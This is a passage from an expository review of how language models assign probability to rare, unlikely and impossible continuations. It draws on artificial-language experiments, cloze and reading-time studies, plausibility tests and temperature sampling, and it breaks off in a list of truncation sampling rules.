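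The learner was a GPT2-medium trained on 30 million sentences. It underestimated the probability of the original sentences, was about right for versions with some edits, and overestimated the probability of heavily scrambled versions. It also overestimated the probability of most sequences of randomly chosen tokens. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that the learner gives too little probability to rare but well-formed sentences and too much to malformed ones.

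The learner could make both errors by shifting a little probability at every step to tokens that don't fit the context. Suppose these tokens have a combined true probability of 0.5% at each step, but the learner gives them 3%. The tokens that do fit then get 97% instead of 99.5%. This barely matters for one token, but a 20-token sentence in which every token fits gets only 60% of its true probability, and a 40-token sentence gets 36%. If one of the 20 tokens doesn't fit, its sixfold overestimate outweighs the small losses on the other 19, and the sentence gets about 3.7 times its true probability.

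In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) built a language in which each word depends only on the two before it, with frequencies taken from a collection of simple stories. A Transformer with 4 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens of this language, systematically gave probability to words that could never come next. Current models also put some probability on invalid tokens, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero.

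The scrambling experiment does not measure how much of the missing probability went to scrambled text, because LeBrun and colleagues made the sequences by editing real samples, not by drawing from the learner. The learner can greatly overestimate the probability of an extremely improbable sequence and still give it almost no probability. The "true" probabilities of scrambled text also come from a neural network that seldom, if ever, saw such text in training, so they may not be informative about English.

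### Languages with more and less entropy

LeBrun and colleagues made four versions of the language by varying the temperature from 0.70 to 1.15. Higher temperatures spread probability over more tokens and so raise the entropy. The researchers trained a GPT2-medium on a million sentences from each version. The errors were larger for the versions with lower entropy at nearly every level of true probability.

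Sentence length may also account for some of this difference. At a temperature of 0.70, a rambling sentence of about 35 words, describing a "republican candidate" who is also a Democrat, has a log probability of −92.7. At 1.15, a 13-word sentence has nearly the same log probability, −90.6: "shortly thereafter, will be a buoyant as the dynamo bust series starts one." Words in the high-entropy language are less predictable, so a shorter sentence can be just as rare.

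Sentences of equal true probability are therefore longer in the low-entropy language, so its errors would be larger even if the error per token were the same. The result does not show that its individual tokens were harder to learn. Zucchet and colleagues found larger errors in contexts with higher entropy, which appears to suggest the opposite.

### A calibrated learner could give the same results

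LeBrun and colleagues sorted sentences by their true probability rather than by the probability the learner assigned them, so even a calibrated learner could produce the same pattern of errors.

Suppose common sentences make up 99% of a language, and a learner gets their probabilities exactly right. Ten rare sentences, each with a probability of 0.1%, make up the other 1%. The learner cannot distinguish them from 990 nonsensical strings that never occur, so it gives all 1,000 strings a probability of 0.001% each.

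| Strings | Number | True probability of each | Learner's probability for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare sentences | 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Nonsensical strings | 990 | 0 | 0.001% |
| Average of both groups | 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

This learner is calibrated, since the strings it assigns a probability of 0.001% have an average true probability of 0.001%. But it underestimates the probability of every rare sentence by a factor of 100 and overestimates that of every nonsense string. An experimenter who sampled sentences from the language would find no error on common sentences and large underestimates on rare ones. Testing scrambled sentences would reveal the overestimates.

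The LeBrun experiment therefore shows that the learners fitted rare sentences poorly, not that they were miscalibrated. An artificial language would also allow a calibration test of whole sentences. The experimenter would draw sentences from the learner, group them by the probability the learner assigns them, and average the ratio of true to assigned probability in each group. For a calibrated learner, every average would be 1.

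### From the artificial language to current models

LeBrun and colleagues say they don't know how much their artificial language differs in structure from a natural one. They think it is probably less structured, which could affect the results to some degree. They still expect natural language to be harder to learn, partly because the learners made smaller errors on high-entropy languages, which seem less structured. The learners also had the same design as the model that generated the text they learned from. This second reason is stronger, because the entropy comparison also reflects differences in sentence length.

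LeBrun and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the main experiment with a different artificial language. They produced this language by training a publicly available GPT2-medium further on web sentences and sampling from it at a temperature of 1. A new learner trained on these samples again underestimated most sentences, especially the rarer ones, and overestimated most random sequences.

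All these models are small and old by current standards. The largest learner was GPT2-large, and the experiment with the most data used only 30 million sentences. These results from 2022 cannot show how large the errors are in models now in use.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested a related prediction on base models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. A model that puts too much probability on odd continuations will sometimes generate them, so its average surprisal will tend to be higher on its own text than on human text. They compared these two averages, which would be equal if the model's probabilities were right.

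The generated text did have higher surprisal, and the gap grew as the text got longer. The trend implies that a tenfold increase in model size reduces the gap by only about 11% on Wikipedia articles and stories, but roughly halves it on computer code. Cao and colleagues found a problem of this kind in much larger models trained on natural text. However, their measure combines errors at single tokens with the effect of continuing from text that already contains errors. Their results also describe base models. Instruction tuning lowers the surprisal of generated text, and in the largest models lowers it too far.

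LeBrun and colleagues conclude that language models spread probability too evenly. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found something different in an artificial language of 1,024 tokens, where each token depends on the preceding 16. They trained 100 small GPT models from scratch at each of 100 sample sizes, up to a million sequences. For 2,000 common contexts, they calculated how often two tokens drawn from the same next-token distribution would match. A value above the true one means a model's probabilities are too concentrated. On average, the models' probabilities were too spread out only at the smallest sample sizes, and too concentrated at most of the others.

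The two findings are compatible, because the measure that Skobelev and colleagues used depends mainly on the most probable tokens. Suppose ten tokens each have a true probability of 10%, so that two draws match 10% of the time. A model gives five of them 14% each and the other five 5% each, and spreads the remaining 5% over thousands of tokens whose true probability is zero. Two draws from the model match about 11% of the time, so by this measure its distribution is too concentrated, even though it gives 5% to tokens that should have none.

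## Sentence endings that people expect and do not expect

Nobody speaks the artificial languages used in these experiments, so a test on real sentences needs a different substitute for the true probabilities. One option is cloze probabilities, which psychologists have collected since the 1950s by asking people to continue unfinished sentences (the cloze task).

### The smallest probability a cloze study can measure

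People agree more on the endings of some sentences than others. The *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* contains completions of 619 German sentences. All 201 participants who completed the German version of "At night, the streetlamp gives off bright" answered "light". On average, though, a sentence got 138 responses with 29 different words among them, and its most frequent word had a cloze probability of 46%.

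Samples of this size are too small to measure low probabilities. With 40 participants, a word's cloze probability is either zero or at least 2.5%. If 1% of all people would give a word, the chance that none of the 40 gives it is 0.99^40, or 67%. With 100 participants, that chance is still 37%, and it rises to 90% for a word that 1 person in 1,000 would give.

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, compare "banana" and "cassowary" as continuations of "I purchased a". They note that measuring a difference between two words that people seldom give would take many millions of participants. If 2 people in a million would answer "banana" and 1 in a million "cassowary", the expected counts among 12 million participants would be 24 and 12, a difference only about twice what chance typically produces.

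### People and Pythia on 3,085 sentences

Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, collected best guesses from at least 100 people for the word completing each sentence, and human raters reviewed the responses. Jacobs and Grobol compared the results with the probabilities of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The sentences are unlikely to appear in the models' training text because psychologists wrote them for experiments.

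Larger models generally matched people better. The best model had 2.8 billion parameters, and its probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with the cloze probabilities (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). It assigned a probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of people gave. For words that 1% or 100% of people gave, its average probability was reasonably close to the human figure, though it could be far off on individual words.

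When three quarters of people expected an ending, the model gave it only a third of its cloze probability. This does not fit the simple account in which models do well on common continuations and badly on rare ones. Jacobs and Grobol describe the shortfall as miscalibration, but they grouped words by cloze probability rather than by the model's probability. With that grouping, even a calibrated model can give likely endings too little probability.

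Jacobs and Grobol also compared the probabilities on a log-odds scale, which spreads out small probabilities. They first rescaled the model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the words people had given. The model still gave most responses too little probability, but it gave the most common ones enough, and perhaps slightly too much. This result is closer to the simple account.

### Why the middle of the scale may differ

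Some of the shortfall in the middle may arise because participants knew that one word would complete the sentence, whereas the model's next token did not have to end it. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", a smaller Pythia model had "new" among its five most likely tokens, presumably because "a new" could lead to a noun. Probability assigned to adjectives leaves less for "hive" or "swarm". Rescaling the model's probabilities over people's responses removes this effect.

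The instruction to give a best guess may also contribute to the gap that Jacobs and Grobol found. Suppose one word has a true chance of 25% and 75 others have 1% each. If everyone gave the likeliest word, its cloze probability would be 100%. If two thirds of people did so and the rest answered in proportion to the true chances, it would be 75%. A model that gave the word 25% would match its true chance exactly and still show the gap. A nearly certain word would get close to 100% in both cases. Nobody has tested this explanation on these sentences.

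Jacobs and Grobol scored each response by its first token alone. About half of the responses (50.4%) were single tokens. For the rest, the score also includes the probability of other words that start with the same token, so the model's probabilities for whole words are lower than the reported figures. Using whole-word probabilities would widen the gap in the middle, and the match at 1% might be partly a product of the scoring.

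### Words that only one person gave

In a sample of 100 responses, a word has a cloze probability of 1% if exactly one person gave it. Many such words have a true probability well below 1% and appear in the sample by chance.

Suppose 100 people each complete a sentence with one word. Thirty words have a true chance of 1% each, 300 have a true chance of 0.1% each, and a few common words make up the rest. On average, about 11 words from the first group and 27 from the second will occur exactly once. All 38 get a cloze probability of 1%, but their true chances average about 0.36%. Compared with the cloze probabilities, a model that gave every word its true chance would appear to underestimate these words by a factor of almost three. A model that averaged 1% on them would appear accurate, even though its average would be almost three times too high.

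The comparison leaves out words that nobody gave, so it cannot show whether a model assigns too much probability to absurd endings, as LeBrun's models did with scrambled text.

An earlier study of the same sentences, *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024), has similar limits. It tested GPT-2, RoBERTa (a model that fills in blanks) and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Most of the models gave people's responses far too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. The Pythia model ranked people's most common response first only 28% of the time.

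Jacobs and colleagues also found that the Pythia model ranked common responses too low and rare ones too high. This is weaker evidence because any ranking mistakes would produce this pattern, since the top response can only move down and the bottom one can only move up.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used the same three models and found weaker agreement with people on words with low cloze probabilities. They suggest this may be partly because so few people gave each of those words. Pythia's probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-2's but only 0.425 with people's, so most of the gap between models and people is not random error specific to each model. The gap could come from biases the models share, chance in the human sample, or the difference between the tasks.

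### How much people's answers vary

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, compared whole distributions of answers. They used the Provo Corpus, which has 55 short passages. About 40 people had guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in these passages. Ilia and Aziz measured the total variation distance between people's answers and a model's:

distance = ½ × Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

Here p(w) is the share of people who gave the word w, and q(w) is the model's probability for it. If half the people answer "tea" and half "coffee", and the model gives the words probabilities of 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.3, the amount of probability that must move from one word to the other to make the distributions match. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common.

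Two halves of the human responses were an average distance of 0.42 apart. With about 20 people in each half, two groups with the same expectations will still differ by chance, so a model cannot be expected to score near zero. The average distance from people was 0.64 for GPT-2 and 0.61 for BLOOM, which is more than a thousand times larger. ChatGPT's average distance was 0.76, because it tended to repeat the same few words when asked 40 separate times for a plausible continuation.

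GPT-2's predictions were close to people's answers where the context left little choice, for example when a verb required a particular preposition. It did worst where people's answers varied most. Ilia and Aziz estimated that they would have to replace about 60% of its distributions with human ones to match the distances between the two halves of the human data.

The expected calibration error (ECE) gave almost the opposite result. GPT-2 had an ECE of 0.02 when measured against the word that came next in the passage, while the human answers had 0.14. Ilia and Aziz conclude that ECE is unreliable for this purpose and advise against using it.

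But the two scores have different targets. ECE checks the top word against the text, which GPT-2 learned to predict. Small samples also bias the human figure, because a word can be the top answer among 40 partly by luck, which makes its share too high on average. GPT-2 can therefore be well calibrated on its top word and still differ greatly from people in how it spreads the remaining probability.

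### When people's guesses differ from text

For a few contexts, researchers can both count what people write and ask people what they expect. Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, chose 300 four-word sentence beginnings that each occurred at least 250 times in a trillion words of web text, and asked 134 students to continue them.

| Beginning | Next word | Share in web text | Share of students |
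|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key | role | 94% | 42% |
| In the winter and | spring | 66% | 40% |
| In the winter and | summer | 4.2% | 32% |
| After a cup of | tea | 39% | 61% |
| It usually takes the | form | 34% | 1.5% |

The correlation between the text probabilities and the students' answers, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.52. The answers were more spread out than the text. In Smith and Levy's fitted model, the probability of an answer is proportional to its text probability raised to the power of 0.79, other things being equal. A word that is 100 times as common as another in the text is therefore only about 38 times as common among the answers. Students also favoured familiar words and words associated with those they had just read. For example, "winter" brings "fall" to mind, although the usual order is "fall and winter".

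A model that matched the web text perfectly would therefore disagree with people on many of these sentences. The spread is also evidence against the idea that people usually give the most likely word. However, Smith and Levy asked for natural continuations, while Peelle and colleagues asked for a best guess, and this difference may have changed how people answered.

People's guesses could differ from text only because the cloze task gives them time to reflect. To check this, Smith and Levy timed 38 other students as they read sentences with some of these continuations. Cloze probability helped to explain reading times even after controlling for the share in web text, while the share in web text added nothing significant after controlling for cloze probability. Some of what makes people's guesses differ from text therefore seems to affect reading too.

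### Reading times and rare words

Reading times are another way to measure what people expect, since readers slow down at unexpected words. Researchers record eye movements, or have participants press a key to reveal each word. They then predict the reading times from word length, word frequency and similar factors, and test how much adding a model's surprisals improves the prediction.

According to Oh and Linzen, earlier studies found that language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. But from about 2022, studies of larger models found that as the models got better at predicting text, they got worse at predicting reading times.

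Rare words account for much of this reversal. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) tested four families of models on four collections of reading times and divided the words in each collection into fifths by frequency. Larger models tended to fit worse, and this tendency was strongest in the rarest fifth, where their surprisals were also much lower than those of smaller models. Readers slowed down more at these words than the larger models' surprisals predicted.

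Oh and Linzen's example is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Suppose readers slow down by 4 milliseconds for each bit of surprisal. If a small model assigns "Tupelo" a surprisal of 15 bits, the predicted delay is 60 milliseconds. If a large model encodes the fact and assigns the word 2 bits, the predicted delay is 8 milliseconds. The delay for a reader who has never learned where Elvis was born will be closer to 60 milliseconds.

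A child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by age 12, according to Oh and Linzen, while the Llama 3 models trained on up to 15 trillion. They add that these models can recall a name from thousands of words earlier, which readers often cannot. They say the evidence that memory causes the mismatch is preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts, where nobody controlled what readers knew or had to remember.

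Oh and colleagues followed Pythia models through training. Learning to predict rare words improved the models' fit to reading times for the first 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting rare words, but their fit to reading times got worse. When the researchers limited the context to the most recent tokens, surprisal on rare words rose more for larger models than for smaller ones. This suggests that larger models rely more on distant context to predict rare words.

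These surprisals come only from words that appeared in the texts, so they do not test calibration. But the larger models also had lower log loss overall, so they probably predict rare words in text better, even though their predictions describe readers less well.

Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose a different explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. An n-gram model predicts a word from counts of short sequences, and a bigram model uses only the word before. Michaelov and Levy suggest that reading times mostly follow these simple statistics, so language models fit reading times worse as they learn more complicated statistics.

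Researchers tested three families of models at many stages of training. For each version, they measured how closely its surprisals followed those of a bigram model and human reading times. The two rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 across the model families, reading measures and two eye-movement datasets.

The proposed reason is timing. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, but the brain response that accompanies activating a word's meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. The eyes may therefore have to move before the reader has fully combined the previous word with the rest of the sentence.

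The evidence is still a correlation, and bigram statistics cannot be the whole explanation, because the best neural models fit reading times slightly better than bigram counts do. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that readers ignore longer context, and they cite findings that stronger models better predict other measures of language processing. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports a related result from 30 models, in which predictions from a model's intermediate layers fitted reading times better than its final predictions. The best layer for each dataset was chosen after the results were known, which favours the intermediate layers.

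### Three changes to GPT-2

Nair and Oh studied why model probabilities tend to predict reading times better than cloze probabilities do. They used the smallest GPT-2 model and six reading measures from three collections of English text. On four of the measures, all from eye tracking, adding GPT-2's surprisals to a prediction based on cloze improved it, but adding cloze to a prediction based on GPT-2 did not. They then removed one possible advantage of GPT-2 at a time and measured the fit again.

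They first reduced GPT-2's resolution to that of a cloze study. For each context, they drew as many words from GPT-2 as there were human responses and estimated probabilities from the counts:

probability = (count + 1) / (number of responses + 200)

The added numbers prevent probabilities of zero. With 40 responses, every word that never came up gets 1/240, or about 0.4%, whether GPT-2 gave it a probability of 0.3% or one in a billion. GPT-2's fit to reading times fell, and it no longer predicted them better than cloze did. Much of the weakness of cloze probabilities may therefore come from small samples. This would also help explain why cloze did well in Smith and Levy's reading experiment, which used continuations people had given.

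The second change removed distinctions between words with similar meanings. Nair and Oh sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into 80 groups and gave each word the total probability of its group, so "couch" and "sofa" would have the same probability if they were in the same group. The fit got worse again. But the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the groups averaged more than 600 tokens each, and one included "leg", "heart" and "tongue". The worse fit shows that differences within such broad groups matter, but not that readers distinguish "couch" from "sofa". The pattern was the same with up to 1,000 groups, though even 1,000 groups average about 50 tokens each.

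In the third change, Nair and Oh set the probability of every token below a frequency threshold to zero, rescaled the others, and then gave all the rare tokens the same small probability in every context. The main threshold was 10,000 occurrences per billion words. If 5,000 tokens were above it, each rare token would get a probability of about 1 in 5,000, even where it is predictable, as "Lumpur" is after "Kuala".

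This change also made the fit significantly worse. The comparison already controlled for word frequency, so the result is not just because people read rare words slowly. GPT-2's probabilities contain information about which contexts make a rare word more or less expected, and readers' behaviour partly matches it. The effect was clearest on the Provo passages. One of the other collections contains only frequent words, so the change could hardly affect it.

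The finding is compatible with the evidence that predicting rare words well makes the fit worse, because the GPT-2 in this experiment is a small model. In the Pythia training runs, learning about rare words improved the fit at first and worsened it only later. Learning when to expect a rare word makes a model more like a reader up to a point, after which further learning makes it less like one.

None of these reading experiments can show whether a model's probabilities for rare words are the right size, because the regression estimates the number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal from the data. If all of a model's surprisals were double what they should be, so that words with a true chance of 1% got 0.01%, the regression would halve the milliseconds per bit and fit just as well.

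### Three targets for one set of probabilities

The statistics of text, people's guesses and people's reading behaviour each favour different models.

| Target | Measure | Models that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Log loss on new text | Larger models |
| People's guesses | Cloze probability | Larger models, though the match is only moderate |
| People's reading | Reading times | Smaller or less trained models, with predictions close to bigram statistics |

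Jacobs and Grobol found signs of this split in their data. As the Pythia models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, their correlation with the statistics of five-word sequences fell from 0.57 to 0.44, while their match with people's guesses improved. People's guesses correlated only weakly with those statistics, at 0.18. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that people may rely more on meaning and distant context when guessing a word, and more on short-range patterns when reading.

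Researchers disagree about what to do with cloze. Some have argued that model probabilities should replace it because they predict reading times better. Nair and Oh object that model probabilities can fit reading times well for the wrong reasons, and call for higher-resolution cloze studies and alternatives such as timed responses. Oh and Linzen would instead change the models, by training them on less text and weakening their memory for earlier words. These changes make sense for modeling human readers, but would probably make the models worse at predicting text.

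Calibration should be measured against text, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. Many readers would not expect "Tupelo" in the sentence about Elvis, but a model's probability of 90% may match how often the word follows in text. Cloze probabilities are still a useful check on endings that many people give. They are much less useful for endings below about 1%, and a gap between them and a model's probabilities may reflect a difference between people and text.

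A model can also learn to match people's guesses more closely. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) trained two models on most of the Provo passages, using all the words that people had given at each point. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, the average distance from people's answers fell from 0.81 to 0.50, compared with 0.44 between two halves of the human responses. Training on only the original next word barely changed the distance. But after training on people's varied answers, Mistral got worse at factual questions with only one right answer.

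## Telling unlikely endings from impossible ones

Cloze studies cannot rank endings that nobody gives, but people can still judge which of those endings make sense. These judgments allow a weaker test of a model's low probabilities. The model should give an unusual ending that makes sense a higher probability than an impossible one, even if neither probability is accurate.

A model can give the tail the right total probability and still fail to separate unlikely endings from impossible ones. Suppose a sentence has 300 unusual but sensible endings, each with a true chance of 0.01%, or 3% together. One model gives each of them 0.01%. Another gives each 0.001% and spreads the remaining 2.7% over nonsensical endings. Full-ECE scores the two models the same, but nine in ten of the endings the second model draws from its tail are nonsense.

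### Possible, typical and related endings

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared sentences that differ in a single word. Their English sentences come from a psychology experiment that varied three properties of the last word. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the".

| Ending | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
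| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

In every impossible sentence, an object does something that only a living being can do. Earlier tests also used such sentences, but usually paired them with typical ones. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, a 2024 paper that defends sentence probabilities as a measure of plausibility, used pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A model that tracked only how typical an event is would get this pair right.

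Michaelov and colleagues counted a model as correct if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%. They published scores for 40 base models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. Each English comparison used 154 pairs.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Average accuracy | Range across models |
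|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 99% | 96–100% |
| doctor | medication | 93% | 86–98% |
| patient | stamp | 95% | 87–99% |
| patient | medication | 75% | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 78% | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 32% | 17–43% |

The models did well when the possible ending was typical. When the possible ending was unrelated to the context and the impossible one was related, all 40 models fell below chance, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability in most pairs. One such pair is "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "the brake". In Mandarin, 25 models scored between 22% and 50% on 57 pairs of this kind.

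A statistical analysis of the individual English pairs found that relatedness, typicality and word frequency each had a separate effect. Models did better when the possible word was more related, more typical or more common, and worse when the impossible word was. Relatedness usually helps predict the next word, as the "doctor" example shows. The hardest comparison includes only cases where the impossible word is the more related one, so the 32% figure does not estimate how often models misrank endings in ordinary text.

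An impossible event could appear in writing more often than an unlikely one, since text contains jokes, metaphors and mistakes. Michaelov and colleagues put a full stop after the last word, which rules out continuations such as "the brake inspector". In the original experiment, people rated the impossible sentences as significantly less plausible than the unlikely ones. The full stop and the ratings make it likely that most of the reversed pairs are real errors, but such sentences are too rare to confirm this by counting them.

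### Larger and newer models

Increasing model size did not solve the problem of telling unlikely endings from impossible ones. Michaelov and colleagues followed Pythia models of ten sizes through training. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, improved from 43% to 92% at preferring "doctor" to "medication", but its accuracy at preferring "guest" to "medication" fell from 46% to 29%. The smallest, with 14 million parameters, reached 30% on the second comparison.

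Newer models did not reliably do better either. The two Gemma 2 models scored 17% and 18% on the hardest comparison, while the two first-generation Gemma models scored 40% and 41%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model scored 38% and the largest 39%. The largest models in use today are far bigger than any of these, and most have had further training, so their accuracy on these pairs is unknown.

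### Information inside the model

Language models' internal states appear to separate possible from impossible events better than their sentence probabilities do. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with "yesterday").

As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lepori and colleagues recorded the activations at the final full stop for pairs of sentences, with one sentence from each of two categories, such as probable and impossible. They subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and averaged the differences over many pairs. This gave a direction from one category towards the other, and they classified new pairs by checking which sentence's activations lay further along it.

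In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probabilities on every distinction tested. It also worked on pairs of sentences designed to mislead, such as "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence ending in "microscope". Sentence probabilities were systematically wrong on such pairs.

Lepori and colleagues then used each measure to predict what share of people would call an event possible. Only 5% of people said someone could clean a cloud. The prediction from Gemma-2-9B's activations was 9%, and the one from its sentence probabilities was 57%.

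The comparison of pairs gives the activations an advantage, because the researchers used labelled sentences to find the directions, while sentence probabilities use no labels. The comparison shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model fully uses it to predict words. In a preliminary test on two models, adding the directions to the activations made the generated text stranger, so the directions have at least some influence on the output.

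### Order and shape

Pairs of sentences test only two endings at a time. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, examined the ranking of the whole vocabulary. They call a token valid if it can lead to at least one acceptable complete answer, and define two requirements:

- Order calibration: every valid token has at least as high a probability as every invalid one.
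- Shape calibration: the probability of each token is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it.

Suppose someone asks for a random US state, and the model's vocabulary has "New" and "Texas" as tokens. Four of the 50 states begin with "New", so shape calibration requires a probability of 8% for "New" and 2% for "Texas". A model could give every valid token a higher probability than any invalid one and still fail shape calibration, for example by giving "New" 60% and "Texas" 1%.

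Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that these two requirements differ from calibration in the usual sense. The requirements compare probabilities with a set of acceptable answers, while the standard calibration test compares them with observed frequencies. The definition of shape also assumes that all valid answers should have the same probability. That is reasonable for a request to name a random state, but not for ordinary text, where "tea" should follow "a cup of" far more often than "mead". A model that perfectly matched the frequencies in text would therefore fail on shape. It could also fail on order, because a common misspelling may occur more often than a rare correct word.

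### Labelling tokens by finishing the text

For an open-ended request such as a story, nobody can list all the valid next tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues approximated the list by forcing the model to use a candidate token and then letting it finish the text greedily, always taking the most probable next token. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B, scored the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality. The token counted as valid if all three scores were at least 9.

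In one example, the researchers tried different tokens after "In" at the start of a story. The top-ranked token, "2045", led to a story with an overall score of 10. So did "Obsidian" at rank 201, "ebriated" (completing "Inebriated") at rank 507, and "Darth" at rank 35,007. Some tokens ranked between these failed, such as "eeded" at rank 208, which produced the misspelling "Ineeded".

They measured how mixed valid and invalid tokens are in the ranking by considering every possible cutoff, keeping the tokens above it and discarding the rest. Precision is the share of kept tokens that are valid. Recall is the share of valid continuations that the model can still generate. Suppose the first seven tokens are valid, valid, invalid, valid, invalid, invalid and valid, all later tokens are invalid, and each valid token allows the same number of valid continuations. Keeping two tokens gives a precision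 of 100% and a recall of 50%. Keeping all seven raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 57%.

In a story written by Qwen3.5-35B, precision fell sharply after the few highest-ranked tokens, while recall was still rising slowly tens of thousands of ranks down. The researchers also tried 100 candidates for each of three consecutive tokens, which produced a million branches. The trade-off between precision and recall got worse with each token, even when they chose the best cutoff separately for every context.

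Across nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models, larger models had only slightly better rankings, as measured by the average trade-off between precision and recall. At 80% precision, recall remained low and did not rise steadily with size. Each average covers only three prompts and positions, so small differences between sizes mean little.

Judge error is a serious problem for these results. On 100 texts, the labels from the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, matched 81% of human labels and 73% of GPT-5.4's. If a model ranked 100 valid tokens above 900 invalid ones, and the judge mislabelled 19% of each group, the judge would mark 171 invalid tokens as valid. These would be scattered through the lower ranks, so a perfect order would look badly mixed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues argue that their labels approximate human judgement well enough, and three of them agreed fairly well when they scored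 texts independently. But with 81% agreement, much of the apparent mixing could still come from the judge.

Greedy completion could also mislabel a token, because the most probable continuation may be bad while another is good. The researchers checked this by drawing ten random continuations for each token instead, and the precision and recall curves hardly changed. The check does not address cases where a token counts as valid but should have a very low probability. This can happen because a capable model finds a good continuation for almost any beginning, as the story about Darth Vader's castle shows.

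A final experiment tested whether low-ranked valid tokens affect the finished text. The researchers restricted the first two tokens to those labelled valid, whatever their rank, and then let the model continue normally. The resulting texts scored 0.40 for variety of meaning, on a scale where 1 is the most varied, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 for sampling without a cutoff. The spread around each figure was 0.11 to 0.15, so the evidence for a gain is only suggestive.

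### Tasks with a known set of valid answers

Judge error disappears if the valid answers are known in advance. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models to name a random US state or produce random digits. In one version of the digit task every sequence was valid, and in another the sum of the digits had to meet a condition. The researchers could calculate the exact probability of every valid answer, and the fair target was an equal probability for each.

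They separated the order of the tokens from the shape of the distribution by using a cutoff rule based on the number of valid tokens at each step, but not on which tokens were valid. The rule kept that many tokens from the top of the ranking. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this worked perfectly on the states at a suitable temperature. The model already ranked the valid tokens at the top, so only the shape of the distribution was wrong.

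The same rule was often close to perfect on unrestricted digits across four model families. It fell clearly short when validity depended on calculating whether the digits' sum met the condition, because some invalid digits ranked above valid ones.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues report problems of order and shape across 14 models and conclude that sampling methods are not the main cause of repetitive answers. The exact tasks support this most clearly for shape. The evidence on order in stories depends on the judge.

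### Why a higher temperature produces nonsense

An obvious remedy for a distribution that is too concentrated is to raise the temperature. Dividing a model's raw scores by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, the form that *Surprise Masking* (2026) uses:

new probability of v = p(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 90%, nine valid alternatives 1% each, and 10,000 invalid tokens 0.0001% each. Every valid token ranks above every invalid one, and the invalid tokens together get only 1%.

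| Temperature | Top token | Nine valid alternatives | 10,000 invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0.003% |
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 39.7% | 17.8% | 42.6% |
| 2.0 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 84.4% |

Raising the temperature to 1.5 doubles the valid alternatives' share of the probability, but it multiplies the invalid tokens' share by more than 40. At 2.0, even the valid alternatives have a smaller share than they started with. Temperature changes each probability according to its size alone, so a higher temperature raises the smallest probabilities by the largest factor, and there are thousands of them.

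Banayeeanzade and colleagues saw this pattern with the US states. Raising the temperature made the states' probabilities more even, but much of the probability moved to invalid answers before the states were close to equally likely.

The damage can be large at temperatures only slightly above the usual settings. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 post-trained models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on 50 multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the others lost at most 10. In those six, the share of replies that reached the length limit or gave no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the share with a wrong answer did not rise. These models lost accuracy mostly because they failed to finish an answer, which is consistent with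 a few bad tokens derailing the text.

### Cutting off the tail

Most systems that sample text can discard the tail before drawing a token. Three common rules, as La Rosa defines them, place the cutoff differently:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to p.
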